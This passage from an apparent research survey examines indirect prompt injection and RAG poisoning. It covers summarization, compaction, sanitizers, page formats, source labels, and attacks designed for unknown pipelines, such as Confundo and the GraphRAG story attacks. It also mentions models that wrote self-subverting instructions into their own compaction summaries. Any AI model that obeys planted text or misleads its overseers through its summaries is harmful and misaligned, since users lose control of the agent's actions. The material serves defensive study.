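Long inputs may also weaken a model's defenses. MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore planted instructions, obeyed at most 1% of them in three benchmarks with short inputs, but 78% in Liu and colleagues' long documents. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so length may not account for the whole gap, but the researchers found in a controlled test that adding harmless text had an effect of its own. They could not tell whether the extra text did this by diluting the defense or by changing the instruction's position. Five 512-token chunks total about 2,600 tokens, far fewer than the longest documents in the long-document benchmark.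 A system that passes on whole documents drops fewer planted instructions, but its model may also be less able to resist them.

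## Does summarizing a document first remove planted instructions?

A length limit drops text based on its position, while an intermediate summary drops text that the model treats as irrelevant or unimportant. Summarizing can therefore remove a planted instruction, unless the summarizing model follows or paraphrases it.

### Four places where a model rewrites the text

Some fetch tools have a second model read a web page and pass on only its answer to a question. Some RAG systems, when building the index, have a model summarize chunks or write notes on their context. In graph-based RAG, a model extracts entities such as people and products from the chunks, records how they are related and summarizes groups of them. When a long session no longer fits in an agent's context window, the software has a model condense the earlier part, which developers call compaction.

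These summarizing models receive different amounts of information about what the user wants. In some systems, the original wording can also reach the main model without passing through the summarizer.

| Place | What the summarizing model knows | How the original wording can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch tool | a specific question about the page | the answer quotes it, or the agent opens the page another way |
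| Notes written at indexing | no question yet | the system stores the notes alongside the chunks |
| Graph-based RAG | no question yet | the system also retrieves the chunks |
| Compaction | the session so far | the summary quotes it, or the agent rereads the source |

### An answer in place of the page

Claude Code's WebFetch is a fetch tool of this kind. To look something up on a page, Claude writes a question. According to Anthropic's documentation, for most pages a separate model call reads the page and returns an answer, and Claude does not see the full text. In many setups, a built-in helper called the web-fetch subagent reads the page. It runs by default on Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's main models.

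Having a reading model answer Claude's question about a page can protect Claude, partly because the answer leaves out text unrelated to the question. If Claude asks when the library opens, a good answer is "from nine to five". It need not include "elderberry" or "fig" from the same page, although most text extraction would keep both words. Anthropic warns that the reply can omit anything Claude did not ask about. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the documentation that called the tool "lossy by design". In Saxton's informal tests, every figure in an answer about a short pricing page was correct. But such an answer doesn't show what the reading model cut or reworded, so Claude cannot tell whether the missing text was a planted instruction or a warning the user needed.

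The other protection is that the model reading the page needs few tools. If it cannot delete files, an instruction to delete them has little effect. The web-fetch subagent can open web pages, so a planted instruction might send it to another address. But Claude gives it only an address and a question, so it should have little private information to leak.

Anthropic's security page lists web page summaries among Claude Code's safeguards against prompt injection, but notes that no system is completely immune. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic explained that the separate context window was meant to keep malicious prompts out. In August 2026, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a request to summarize a web page could still lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code, as reported in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The protection applied only while the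 agent used the summarizing tool.

Other products built on the same models may not have this step. The web fetch tool in Anthropic's developer API retrieves the full content of a page, though a newer version lets Claude write code that filters the content before it enters the context window. So a planted instruction that would reach Claude Code only as part of an answer, if at all, could reach another company's Claude application word for word.

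### Deleting commands or rephrasing them

Some defenses use a model to clean outside text without shortening it to an answer. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, the Sanitizer, which receives the user's task and each tool's output, removes whatever looks like a planted instruction and passes the rest to the agent. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes another tool that removes instructions from outside text. The agent in the results below was GPT-4o. Agent Security Bench, like AgentDojo, is a collection of simulated tasks with planted instructions.

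| Defense and benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer, AgentDojo | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 69.2% |
| Sanitizer, Agent Security Bench | 68.8% → 16.3% | 72.8% → 64.3% | 68.8% → 63.4% |
| PISanitizer, AgentDojo | 48% → 3% | 82% → 71% | 40% → 67% |

On AgentDojo, both tools removed nearly all successful attacks and helped the agent finish its real work under attack. Without an attack, they lowered its success rate by about ten percentage points. PISanitizer examines 13 cases in which cleaning hurt the result, and in 11 of them the text contained harmless instructions that the task required. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the cleaner can't easily tell whether the account in the file is legitimate.

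The cleaning prompt in *VIGIL* (2026), which is meant for tool descriptions, has the model delete entire sentences that contain a direct command or words such as "must", "should" or "please". Applied to ordinary documents, it would remove most of a recipe or a safety manual.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks' attacks are too weak for their own zero attack success rate to prove security. They propose stronger tests in which another model rewrites the attack after each failure. A blind attacker can't do that, so the benchmarks' fixed attacks are closer to what a blind attacker could attempt. But a blind attacker can still write something less conspicuous than a benchmark's stock wording. On Agent Security Bench, the attacks that still succeeded often involved actions that looked harmless, so the Sanitizer left them in.

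Paraphrasing works much less well. *INFUSE* includes a test in which software rephrased everything the agent read. On a set of tasks and attacks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them, this lowered average attack success from 58.2% to 41.9%. Attack success rose for two of the five models, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so it can preserve a planted instruction too. Rephrasing can break an attack that depends on an exact string of odd characters, but it may also turn a clumsy command into a clear one. Telling the agent not to follow instructions in outside content worked far better, reducing attack success to 14.3%.

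### Summaries written before anyone asks

When a RAG system summarizes documents while building its index, no user has asked a question yet, so the summarizing model cannot omit text as irrelevant to the question. Some systems have the model write a note describing where each chunk belongs in its document. If the system stores that note with the original chunk, any planted instruction in the chunk remains. If the model also rereads the whole document to write each note, an instruction planted in a 40-chunk document has 40 chances to influence a note, including notes on chunks that do not contain it. If a summary replaces the chunk instead, it may permanently remove the instruction or permanently store a reworded version.

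The clearest measurements of how rewriting affects planted text at this stage come from graph-based RAG, though they concern false claims rather than commands. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG, the older poisoning method that also did poorly in large collections. For each question, the method added five short passages that gave a wrong answer. The table shows its success rates against an ordinary RAG system and two graph-based ones, GraphRAG and LightRAG, on about 300 questions in each of four subject areas.

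| Questions | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

The graph-based systems reduced attack success by 10 to 34 points. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model that extracts the entities, GPT-4o-mini in these tests. It sometimes left out the key part of a planted passage, and when given a planted passage together with a genuine one, it tended to record the genuine claim. The search then favored relations between well-connected entities, and a newly invented claim has few connections. The figures do not separate the effect of rewriting from that of the search.

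Commands should be even less likely than false claims to survive extraction, because an order to an AI is not a fact about a person or product and has no natural place in the graph. *KEPo* (2026) reports that simple prompt injections perform poorly against GraphRAG because they do not change the structure of the graph. However, GraphRAG can give the answering model the retrieved chunks along with the entities and summaries, so a command that the extraction dropped may still reach the model in its original wording.

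Text written to suit the extraction gets through much more easily. Liang's group planted false relations, added further relations to support them, and put them all in a coherent story. This attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases. The attacker could not see the collection or the graph but did know the questions, which a blind attacker would have to guess. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changing less than 0.05% of the text in a collection cut a system's accuracy from 95% to 50%. Extraction therefore seems to filter out text that looks out of place, including many commands, but readily lets through false statements in the expected form.

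### A summary in the user's position

Compaction can give a planted instruction more authority than it had in the document. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. The next model therefore received another model's text, based partly on outside documents, where it normally receives the user's own words.

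The summary prompts can add to the problem. Codex's prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, calls for the user's preferences and "clear next steps". Another passage directs the next model to build on the work already done. A planted instruction becomes part of the agent's plan if the summarizing model lists it as a next step.

Fei's group tested the effect of summarization on Progent, a security program that uses the user's request to set which actions an agent may take. They had it set new permissions for every request, because permissions fixed at the start of a session blocked most later tasks. Progent blocked the planted instructions before the session was summarized. After GPT-4o-mini summarized it, the attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 without Progent.

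In a further test, the position of a summary affected how often the attack succeeded. An agent received the same summaries in two ways. When they arrived as user messages, the agent made the attacker's bank transfer in 34 of 64 cases. When they arrived as tool results, between markers that identified them as outside text, it did so in only 5.

Of the 1,472 summaries that Fei and colleagues examined, 918 (62%) omitted the attacker's account number or address, and Progent never included it in the permissions that followed. In 20 sessions with DRIFT, a program that filters text before compaction, the planted text got past the filter 11 times but appeared in only 4 summaries. Longer sessions did not reliably help. Under Claude Code's default prompt, adding harmless material around the planted text did not make summaries much more likely to omit the attacker's account.

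The agent can also follow a planted instruction after a summary omits the attacker's account. In some cases, such a summary still left Progent with permissions loose enough to allow a transfer to anyone. When the researchers ran the agent under such permissions, it completed the attacker's transfer in 26 of 80 cases, each time after rereading the document that contained the instruction.

When a summary kept the attacker's account, its wording strongly affected whether Progent's new permissions named that account. Gemini CLI's prompt tended to produce summaries that described the transfer as blocked, and the permissions named the account in 3 of 20 such cases. OpenHands' prompt produced summaries that listed the transfer as pending work, and the permissions named the account in 9 of 11. Across the products' prompts, the permissions named the account in 7 of 230 cases where the summary used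 a warning word such as "suspicious" or "injection", and in 349 of 536 where it did not.

### When the instruction looks like information

Newer models are much better at adding such warnings. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the planted instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account. But they rarely flagged the same account when it appeared as plain information without a command.

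In one experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions based on the user's own messages never allowed it. An agent acting on the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 cases. The notice contained no planted instruction in the strict sense, but the summary put its account number next to the one the user had given, and the user later gave the command to pay.

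Fei and colleagues prove that a better summary cannot fully solve this. Let *p*(genuine) be the chance that a system accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and *p*(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forged notice. If the system sees only text, with no record of who wrote it, then:

```
p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D
```

Here *D* is the total variation distance between the texts the system would see from genuine notices and from forged ones. It is 1 if the two kinds never look alike and 0 if they are statistically identical, in which case the system must accept both equally often. A command addressed to an AI is easier to catch because ordinary notices do not contain one.

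The proposed solution is to give Progent the user's messages word for word while the agent continues to work from the summary. With this setup, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked sessions. In a related change on October 15, 2026, OpenAI made the reviewer that checks Codex's actions treat compaction summaries as the assistant's words, not the user's.

Compaction can also discard the user's safeguards. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that an agent can reread its files after compaction, but a rule that existed only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. A user who wrote "ask me before paying anyone new" may lose that protection while the attacker's account number remains. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares two compaction prompts in use and finds that the coding agent Pi's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, while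 a general prompt from Anthropic does not.

A summary can contain unwanted instructions even if no outsider planted any. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI found some of its models in training had put instructions to subvert themselves in their own compaction summaries. Instructions that an outsider did plant can persist through long-term memory. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's routine memory update can store planted text from a web page and bring it into later sessions, when the page is no longer in the context.

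### The question, the reader and the format

Summarizing removes planted instructions best when the question is narrow and unrelated to them. If a lawyer asked for the filing date of Elliott's motion, the answer would not need to mention his hidden text. A request to summarize the whole motion is riskier. Elliott's instruction to treat the clerk's ruling as a mistake resembles the motion's real argument, so a summary could include it without showing that it was addressed to an AI. If a user asks an agent to follow an installation guide, a useful answer has to contain commands, and a planted command may look like the others.

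The strength of the model that reads the page matters too, because the main model never sees the page and is unlikely to catch the reading model's mistakes. Operators often choose a small, cheap model for this job because it has to read a lot of text, but small models vary widely in how well they resist planted instructions. In INFUSE, these instructions compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 33.8%, though both were acting as agents, not summarizers. For the larger Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts on another benchmark, rising to 5% or 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Even a model that resists commands this well may include false information from the page in its summary, such as a wrong account number.

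Restricting the format of the answer limits what the model reading the document can pass on. Free text can carry a complete instruction, but restricting the format helps only in part. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that it lowered the success rate of one attack on summaries of security logs from 96% to 38%. Checking the answer's accuracy can also require free text. Saxton recommends asking for the exact sentence behind every figure so that software can check it against the page, but exact quotation also lets an attacker's sentence through unchanged. Saxton therefore gives the reading to a subagent that cannot run commands, write files or use the network. An operator who needs only a date can go further and accept only a date from the model. No instruction fits in a date field, though a planted instruction could still make the model return the wrong date.

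## Are models more likely to obey planted text once page structure is gone?

Converting a page to plain text removes some planted instructions. It also removes the signs that the rest were hidden, so a model may be more likely to obey the ones that remain.

If models obey planted instructions more often once page structure is gone, that can offset the loss of instructions during conversion. A converter that drops 70% of planted instructions still raises attack success if models obey the remaining 30% more than 3.3 times as often as they would have on the original page.

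### A hundred instructions in four formats

Khodayari and colleagues tested this with instructions they had found on real pages. They removed duplicate wordings, chose a random page for each remaining instruction, and drew a sample of 100. They then asked 13 models to summarize each page in four formats: plain text extracted with Beautiful Soup, the HTML source, the raw response with its headers, and a Playwright snapshot, which is a page outline that browsing agents often use. They read the output of all 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction, for example by switching to German, and whether it had pointed it out.

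The counts and the last column in this table follow from the percentages and totals they published.

| Format | Runs that obeyed (of 1,300) | Share that obeyed | Share that failed | Share that obeyed, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 51 | 3.9% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| HTML source | 14 | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 14 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 2 | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.2% |

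Models obeyed planted instructions most often in plain text, but model size also mattered. The next table groups the models by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-mini, have no published size.

| Class | Models | Obeyed, all formats | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 3 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
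| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 5 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 3 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 2 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

On plain text alone, small models obeyed planted instructions in 8.0% of runs, and the other classes did so in 2.4% to 3.4%. In six runs, the model pointed out an instruction and followed it anyway.

The sample included each wording only once, so the few stock phrases that make up most of the collection had little weight in the experiment. These rates therefore describe distinct instructions rather than the typical instruction on the web.

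### Failed runs and lost instructions

About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw-response runs failed because the input was too long for some models' context windows. Failed runs produced no summary, so they account for part of the low obedience in these formats. Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading that low obedience as resistance.

Leaving out the failed runs barely changes the comparison, though. Runs with snapshots rarely failed, and models obeyed planted text in them less than a third as often as in plain text. The evidence is even clearer for the seven medium and closed models. They obeyed only 17 times in plain text and never in the other three formats, although at least 1,785 runs in those three formats produced an answer.

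Small models benefited less from structure. They obeyed 24 times in 300 plain-text runs and 26 times in the 900 runs with other formats.

Some instructions may also have been missing from the plain-text input, because Beautiful Soup normally drops comments and headers. A model could not have obeyed instructions it never received, so the rate among those that survived conversion may be higher than 3.9%. The study does not report how many of the 100 survived in each format, so readers cannot calculate that rate.

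Models obeyed roughly 3.9% to 13% of the instructions that survived. The rate would be 3.9% if all 100 had survived. It would be about 13% if the sample had the same mix of carriers as the whole collection, since only about 30% of the instructions would then have survived. The 13% figure is probably too high, because many headers repeat the same few phrases and the researchers kept each phrase only once.

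In this experiment, flattening increased attack success overall, even though it removed some of the instructions. The raw response contained all 100 instructions, yet models obeyed them only twice, so lost instructions cannot explain why plain text had the highest rate.

### Which part of the structure helps?

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to structural cues in HTML, such as comment tags and styles that hide text, which can make a model less likely to follow an instruction. This is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. For example, the HTML and raw inputs were much longer than the plain text, so the instruction made up a smaller part of the input.

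Snapshots were not especially long, but they often lacked the information models would have needed to tell which text was hidden. A Playwright outline does not record color or type size, and poor contrast was the most common way to hide instructions in HTML elements. Models may instead have obeyed planted instructions less often in snapshots because some instructions were missing, or because the outline format made a command look less like a request.

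Research on how models identify a speaker supports the second explanation. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model was treating a passage as the user's words, a tool's output or something else. They then put user-written messages between the markers for tool output. In four open models, the classifier still assigned a probability of 76% to 88% that the model was treating the text as the user's.

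In a further test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, 2% succeeded when the command registered least as the user's words and 70% when it registered most. A command may look more like a person's request in running text than when it is surrounded by tags and attributes, which may make it look like part of a file. This is a conjecture, because Ye and colleagues did not test web formats.

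### Structure did not always help

An earlier test shows that models can obey a planted instruction even when the markup reveals where it was hidden. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, made 282 web pages, half clean and half with an instruction hidden in one of eight places. They gave two models the HTML source and visible text of each page and asked for a one-paragraph summary. Llama 4 Scout followed the planted instruction on 29.3% of the injected pages and Gemma 9B IT on 15.7%.

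| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta description | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |

These successes add up to each model's total, so the other four hiding places (display:none, alt text, labels for screen readers and an encoded attribute) never worked. The researchers assigned hiding places to pages at random, so the counts are not success rates.

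Instructions in comments worked 19 times, even though both models could see the comment markers. The meta description may have worked well for Llama because a page's author uses it to summarize the page, which was also the model's task. Page structure can therefore make an instruction seem more authoritative, as well as help a model recognize that it was planted.

The study does not show whether plain text would have been worse, because the models always received both versions. Its rates are also hard to compare with those of Khodayari and colleagues, who used instructions from real pages. Verma and Yadav wrote their own for the test, and at least one targeted the summary's style by making the model write like a pirate. Both models are now more than a year old.

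### Recognizing an instruction in different formats

In *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark from October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected 38,675 planted instructions, most of them from real websites, and put each into a rewritten page. They produced HTML, Markdown, accessibility-tree and screenshot versions of each page. They solved the problem of lost instructions by keeping only pages whose instruction appeared in all four versions. They then asked 16 models whether pages contained an injection.

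The text format made almost no difference for the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, which had F1 scores (out of 100) of 91.6 on HTML, 91.3 on Markdown and 91.6 on the accessibility tree. DeepSeek V3.1, an older model, varied more, scoring 79.1, 70.4 and 76.3. Structure did not help every model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on Markdown and the accessibility tree than on HTML.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. When pages came as Markdown, recall fell by only about 4 points for instructions that openly told the model to disregard earlier ones, but by 14 to 16 points for three other kinds, including those that assign the model a new role. Structural cues therefore seem to matter most when the wording does not make the instruction obvious. If so, flattening would help an attacker who writes something inconspicuous more than one who copies a stock phrase.

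These results concern recognition, and a model that recognizes an instruction may still obey it. Chen and colleagues had 15 of the models carry out tasks on the injected pages. When a model followed an instruction, it had flagged the same page in the separate detection test 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures count even partial steps toward carrying out the instruction. The benchmark does not compare obedience between formats.

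*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured obedience in a small comparison that did not include plain text. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 trials when the model received only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. The difference was not statistically significant, so letting the model see the page as a person would did not noticeably protect it.

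### From summaries to agents

The four-format experiment asked for a single summary and gave the models no tools. A model that obeyed the planted instruction could produce a strange summary but could not send an email or delete a file. It also had no later steps in which to return to the instruction or notice its mistake. Khodayari and colleagues expect that obedience could be higher or lower on other tasks.

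Agents in *INFUSE* did much worse. Attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs across 19 models, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. But *INFUSE* used long command-line tasks and attacks written for that setting, so the difference does not come from tools alone.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) isolates the effect of tools more directly, though for instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. Without tools, no model complied in more than 16.9% of cases, but compliance rose sharply for every model when tools were available. Part of that increase may reflect better reading rather than greater obedience, because a model that can run code can decode characters it would otherwise miss.

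The instructions that people plant on real websites still seem weak against agents. Chen and colleagues replayed 1,024 of their benchmark's attacks, unchanged, against seven models with tools. The attacks fully succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, which is close to the plain-text rate for summaries. The tasks differ, but the similarity suggests that the low rates in the earlier experiment were not just a result of asking for summaries.

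### Giving the model labels

An operator who needs plain text can restore some of the missing information with labels. A source label marks a passage as coming from outside, and a visibility label would show whether a person could see it. The software can add a source label after flattening, since it fetched the page. It can add a visibility label only if it recorded what was hidden before the converter discarded the styling.

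Source labels have worked well in simple tests. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that spotlighting, the marking method from 2024, cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. Spotlighting's inventors warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it. According to *PARSE* (2026), marking works on obvious injections but gives the model no signal when the planted text resembles the rest of the document.

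Labels work much better in some current models than in others. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as office assistants that remembered details from documents between sessions. Each model encountered 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier, and later received requests that depended on those details. In one condition, the assistant's notes had no source labels. In another, each note had a label showing whether it came from the user or an outside document. The table shows how often the planted items led to a wrong action.

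| Model | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% |

When a trusted and an untrusted note were both available and the model used one of them, it always used the trusted note. When only an untrusted note was available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on it and asked the user instead, while Llama acted on it in 347 of 349 cases and Terra in 145 of 214. Terra is a recent model, so a model's age does not fully explain whether it follows the labels.

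The planted texts were simple, and many were false statements rather than commands. Memory notes are also shorter and tidier than web pages. Still, the result fits the compaction test by Fei's group, in which an agent made the attacker's transfer far less often when the same summary was marked as outside text.

Labels also made Gemini ask the user more often. With no attacker present, the share of requests it completed without asking fell from 100% to 70%, partly because the memory software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes, so the assistant had to ask again.

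Other studies that Motwani reviews also disagree about labels. In a study by Zhan and colleagues, labels reduced unauthorized actions from about half of cases to a few percent across seven models. In a smaller study by Kwon, an "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that for any marking that preserves the content, there is a possible model that reacts to marked text exactly as another reacts to unmarked text. Protection therefore depends on how the particular model responds to the marks. To address this, *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building labels for the source of each passage into the model's internal processing, so that it does not have to infer authority from wording.

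There is much less evidence on visibility labels. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows that such labels are practical, because its HTML and accessibility trees mark individual elements as visible. A source label may be enough when a model only has to summarize a page, because the model then has no reason to follow any instruction on it. A visibility label could help more when the user wants the agent to follow an installation guide, because the legitimate steps and the planted one come from the same page. Researchers could measure the label's effect by giving a model the same plain text with and without a note identifying the planted line as hidden, but none of these studies made that comparison.

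## Does not knowing the pipeline stop an attacker?

Conversion, filtering, chunking, truncation and summarization can each stop a planted instruction, and an attacker who can't see the pipeline doesn't know which of these steps it uses. This defeats many careless attempts, but it protects much less against someone who expects pipelines to differ and writes instructions to work in many of them.

### Losses at every step

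A planted instruction has to survive every step, so the survival rates multiply. Suppose a page goes through conversion, chunking, retrieval and summarizing, and each step passes on 70% of the planted instructions that reach it. Then 24% survive all four. If the model follows 5% of those, the attack success rate is 1.2%.

In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in AI search products, which usually reword the user's question, search the web and have a model write an answer with links. They collected 1,000 websites that had used forbidden tricks to rank on Google, rather than pages with planted instructions, and paired each site with the query it ranked for. They then put every query to nine products three times and checked whether the answer linked to the site.

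The products searched in 84.3% of cases. The site appeared in the results of 1.8% of those searches, and when it appeared, the final answer included it 14.8% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives about two links per thousand attempts.

The people who built these sites were in much the same position as a blind content attacker, because they were targeting Google and not AI search. Rewording the query alone defeated most of the sites. When the researchers ran the reworded queries on Google, 98% no longer returned the site. But the overall result probably overstates the protection. Because the researchers chose sites that ranked on Google, many would have dropped out of any other search engine's results. Also, for 600 of the 1,000 sites, the query came from a list of terms related to illegal or prohibited content, which models often refuse to discuss.

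A blind attacker also cannot correct a bad guess. An attacker who could query the system would notice that an instruction in a comment had no effect, and would move it. Many people who plant instructions seem to leave bad guesses in place. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in carriers that common text extractors drop, and many had been there for at least a year.

### Why a blind guess can be a good one

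Multiplying the pass rates of each step gives the overall survival rate only if each rate is measured on the instructions that reach that step. Rates from testing each step separately can give too low a result, because the same instructions tend to survive every step. Suppose half of all instructions would pass all four steps of a pipeline and the other half would fail every one. Each step tested alone would have a pass rate of 50%, and the product of the four rates would be about 6%, even though half of the instructions would survive the pipeline.

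In real pipelines, one lucky or sensible choice can help an attacker at several steps. A short sentence in visible body text, for example, passes through most converters, contains nothing for a visibility filter to detect, and usually fits in one chunk.

Attackers can also learn about pipelines without seeing the target, because the popular converters are few and open source. Anyone can install them and see what they do to a file, so an attacker can get feedback from a similar system though the target gives none.

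Finally, one page may have many readers. If *n* systems read it and each attack succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)^n
```

If an attack has the 1.2% chance from the example above against each of 100 systems, independently, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 70%. The true figure would be lower because systems share converters and models, so attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes is 1.2 either way. Not knowing the pipeline is therefore a serious obstacle to attacking one particular company, but a smaller one for an attacker who will accept any victim.

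### An early test with hidden settings

De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024), in *Rag 'n Roll*, ran one of the first tests of an attacker who cannot see the pipeline on complete RAG systems. Their attacker could add documents to the collection and knew roughly what users would ask, but did not know the system's model, search method or settings. The added documents gave false answers and contained no commands. The test varied only the steps from chunking onward, so it provides no evidence about the effect of parsing.

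The collection had a genuine document for each of 119 questions, plus 3,000 unrelated documents. Without an attack, the default system answered 75% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added a document with a false answer, either plain or altered with one of several methods meant to raise its search ranking. Most of these methods produced the false answer at most about 40% of the time. The best reached about 60%, counting answers that gave both the true and the false version.

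The researchers changed the settings one at a time, including the chunk size, the overlap, the search method, the reranker, the number of chunks passed to the model, and the model itself. Chunk size and overlap hardly mattered. One reranker reduced the attacks but also halved the share of correct answers when there was no attack. Passing on fewer chunks helped the attacker, because the genuine answer was then less likely to be among them.

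They also combined the settings that looked best into one tuned system. The table compares it with the default system, both for a plain document and for Query+, one of the more successful ranking methods.

| System | Added document | True answer | False answer | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Plain | 42.9% | 19.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| Default | Query+ | 38.7% | 38.7% | 19.3% | 3.4% |
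| Tuned | Plain | 68.9% | 21.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Tuned | Query+ | 61.3% | 31.9% | 4.2% | 2.5% |

De Stefano and colleagues conclude that pipeline settings did little to stop the attacks. The table supports this for answers that were simply false. But the tuned system gave almost no answers that included both the true and false versions. If those answers count as successful attacks, Query+'s success rate fell from 58% to 36%. Much of that improvement may be due to the change of model, since the tuned system used GPT-4 instead of the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

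Two plain documents containing the false answer did about as well as one optimized for ranking. With six plain documents, the false answer prevailed about 60% of the time when the collection had one genuine document on the question, about 55% when it had two, and about 45% when it had four. These figures come from only 20 questions, but they suggest a defense that doesn't depend on hiding the pipeline, which is to include several genuine documents on each topic.

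De Stefano and colleagues call the answering model the last line of defense, because planted documents that ranked high in the search often failed to produce the false answer. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that retrieval was the main obstacle in its tests. It tested a command to give the same fixed answer to every question, on 11 models and 11 sets of questions. Once the search had selected the document, nearly every model obeyed. The models it names are open ones with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger and newer models resist far more of the instructions they receive, so an attacker targeting them may have to overcome both the search and the model's resistance.

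### Writing for many pipelines at once

The attacker in *Rag 'n Roll* used other researchers' methods for ranking well in search, most of which did not account for how a splitter might cut the text. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who prepares for different ways of cutting the text. This attacker cannot access or query the target system and does not know how it processes documents, which search method it uses or which model writes the answers. The attacker does choose in advance which questions to target.

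For a known pipeline *T*, an attacker would choose the planted text *p* that works best in *T*. When *T* is unknown, the attacker can choose the text that works best on average:

```
choose p to maximize the average of success(T(d + p)) over many possible T
```

Such text may not be the best for any one pipeline, but it fails in fewer of them. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to write such passages, using substitutes for the parts of a RAG system during training. As in *Rag 'n Roll*, the passages contained false claims rather than commands.

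In the main test, on questions about the Harry Potter books, the system used chunks of 128 tokens and passed the best three to the language model. Confundo's passages produced the intended false answer 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best of four older methods. When users worded their questions in ways the attacker hadn't expected, Confundo's success rate fell by about 7%, while the older methods' rates fell by 40% to 50%.

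The researchers then changed the parts of the system that the attacker could not see. Confundo did best at every chunk size they tried. Its success rate fell slightly as chunks grew, because its short passage made up less of each chunk. Some older methods improved with larger chunks because the splitter cut their passages less often. Search methods not used in training still found Confundo's passages almost every time. With different answering models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its success rate stayed between 86% and 92%.

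Some processing steps did lower the success rate, as these results with Llama-3-8B show.

| Added step | Confundo's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Software rephrases the question | 81% |
| A reranker reorders the chunks | 78% |
| Software rephrases the retrieved text | 76% |
| Software rephrases both | 73% |

Even the strongest combination left Confundo well above AuthChain's result with no added step. Reranking hardly affected AuthChain, which stayed at about 55%.

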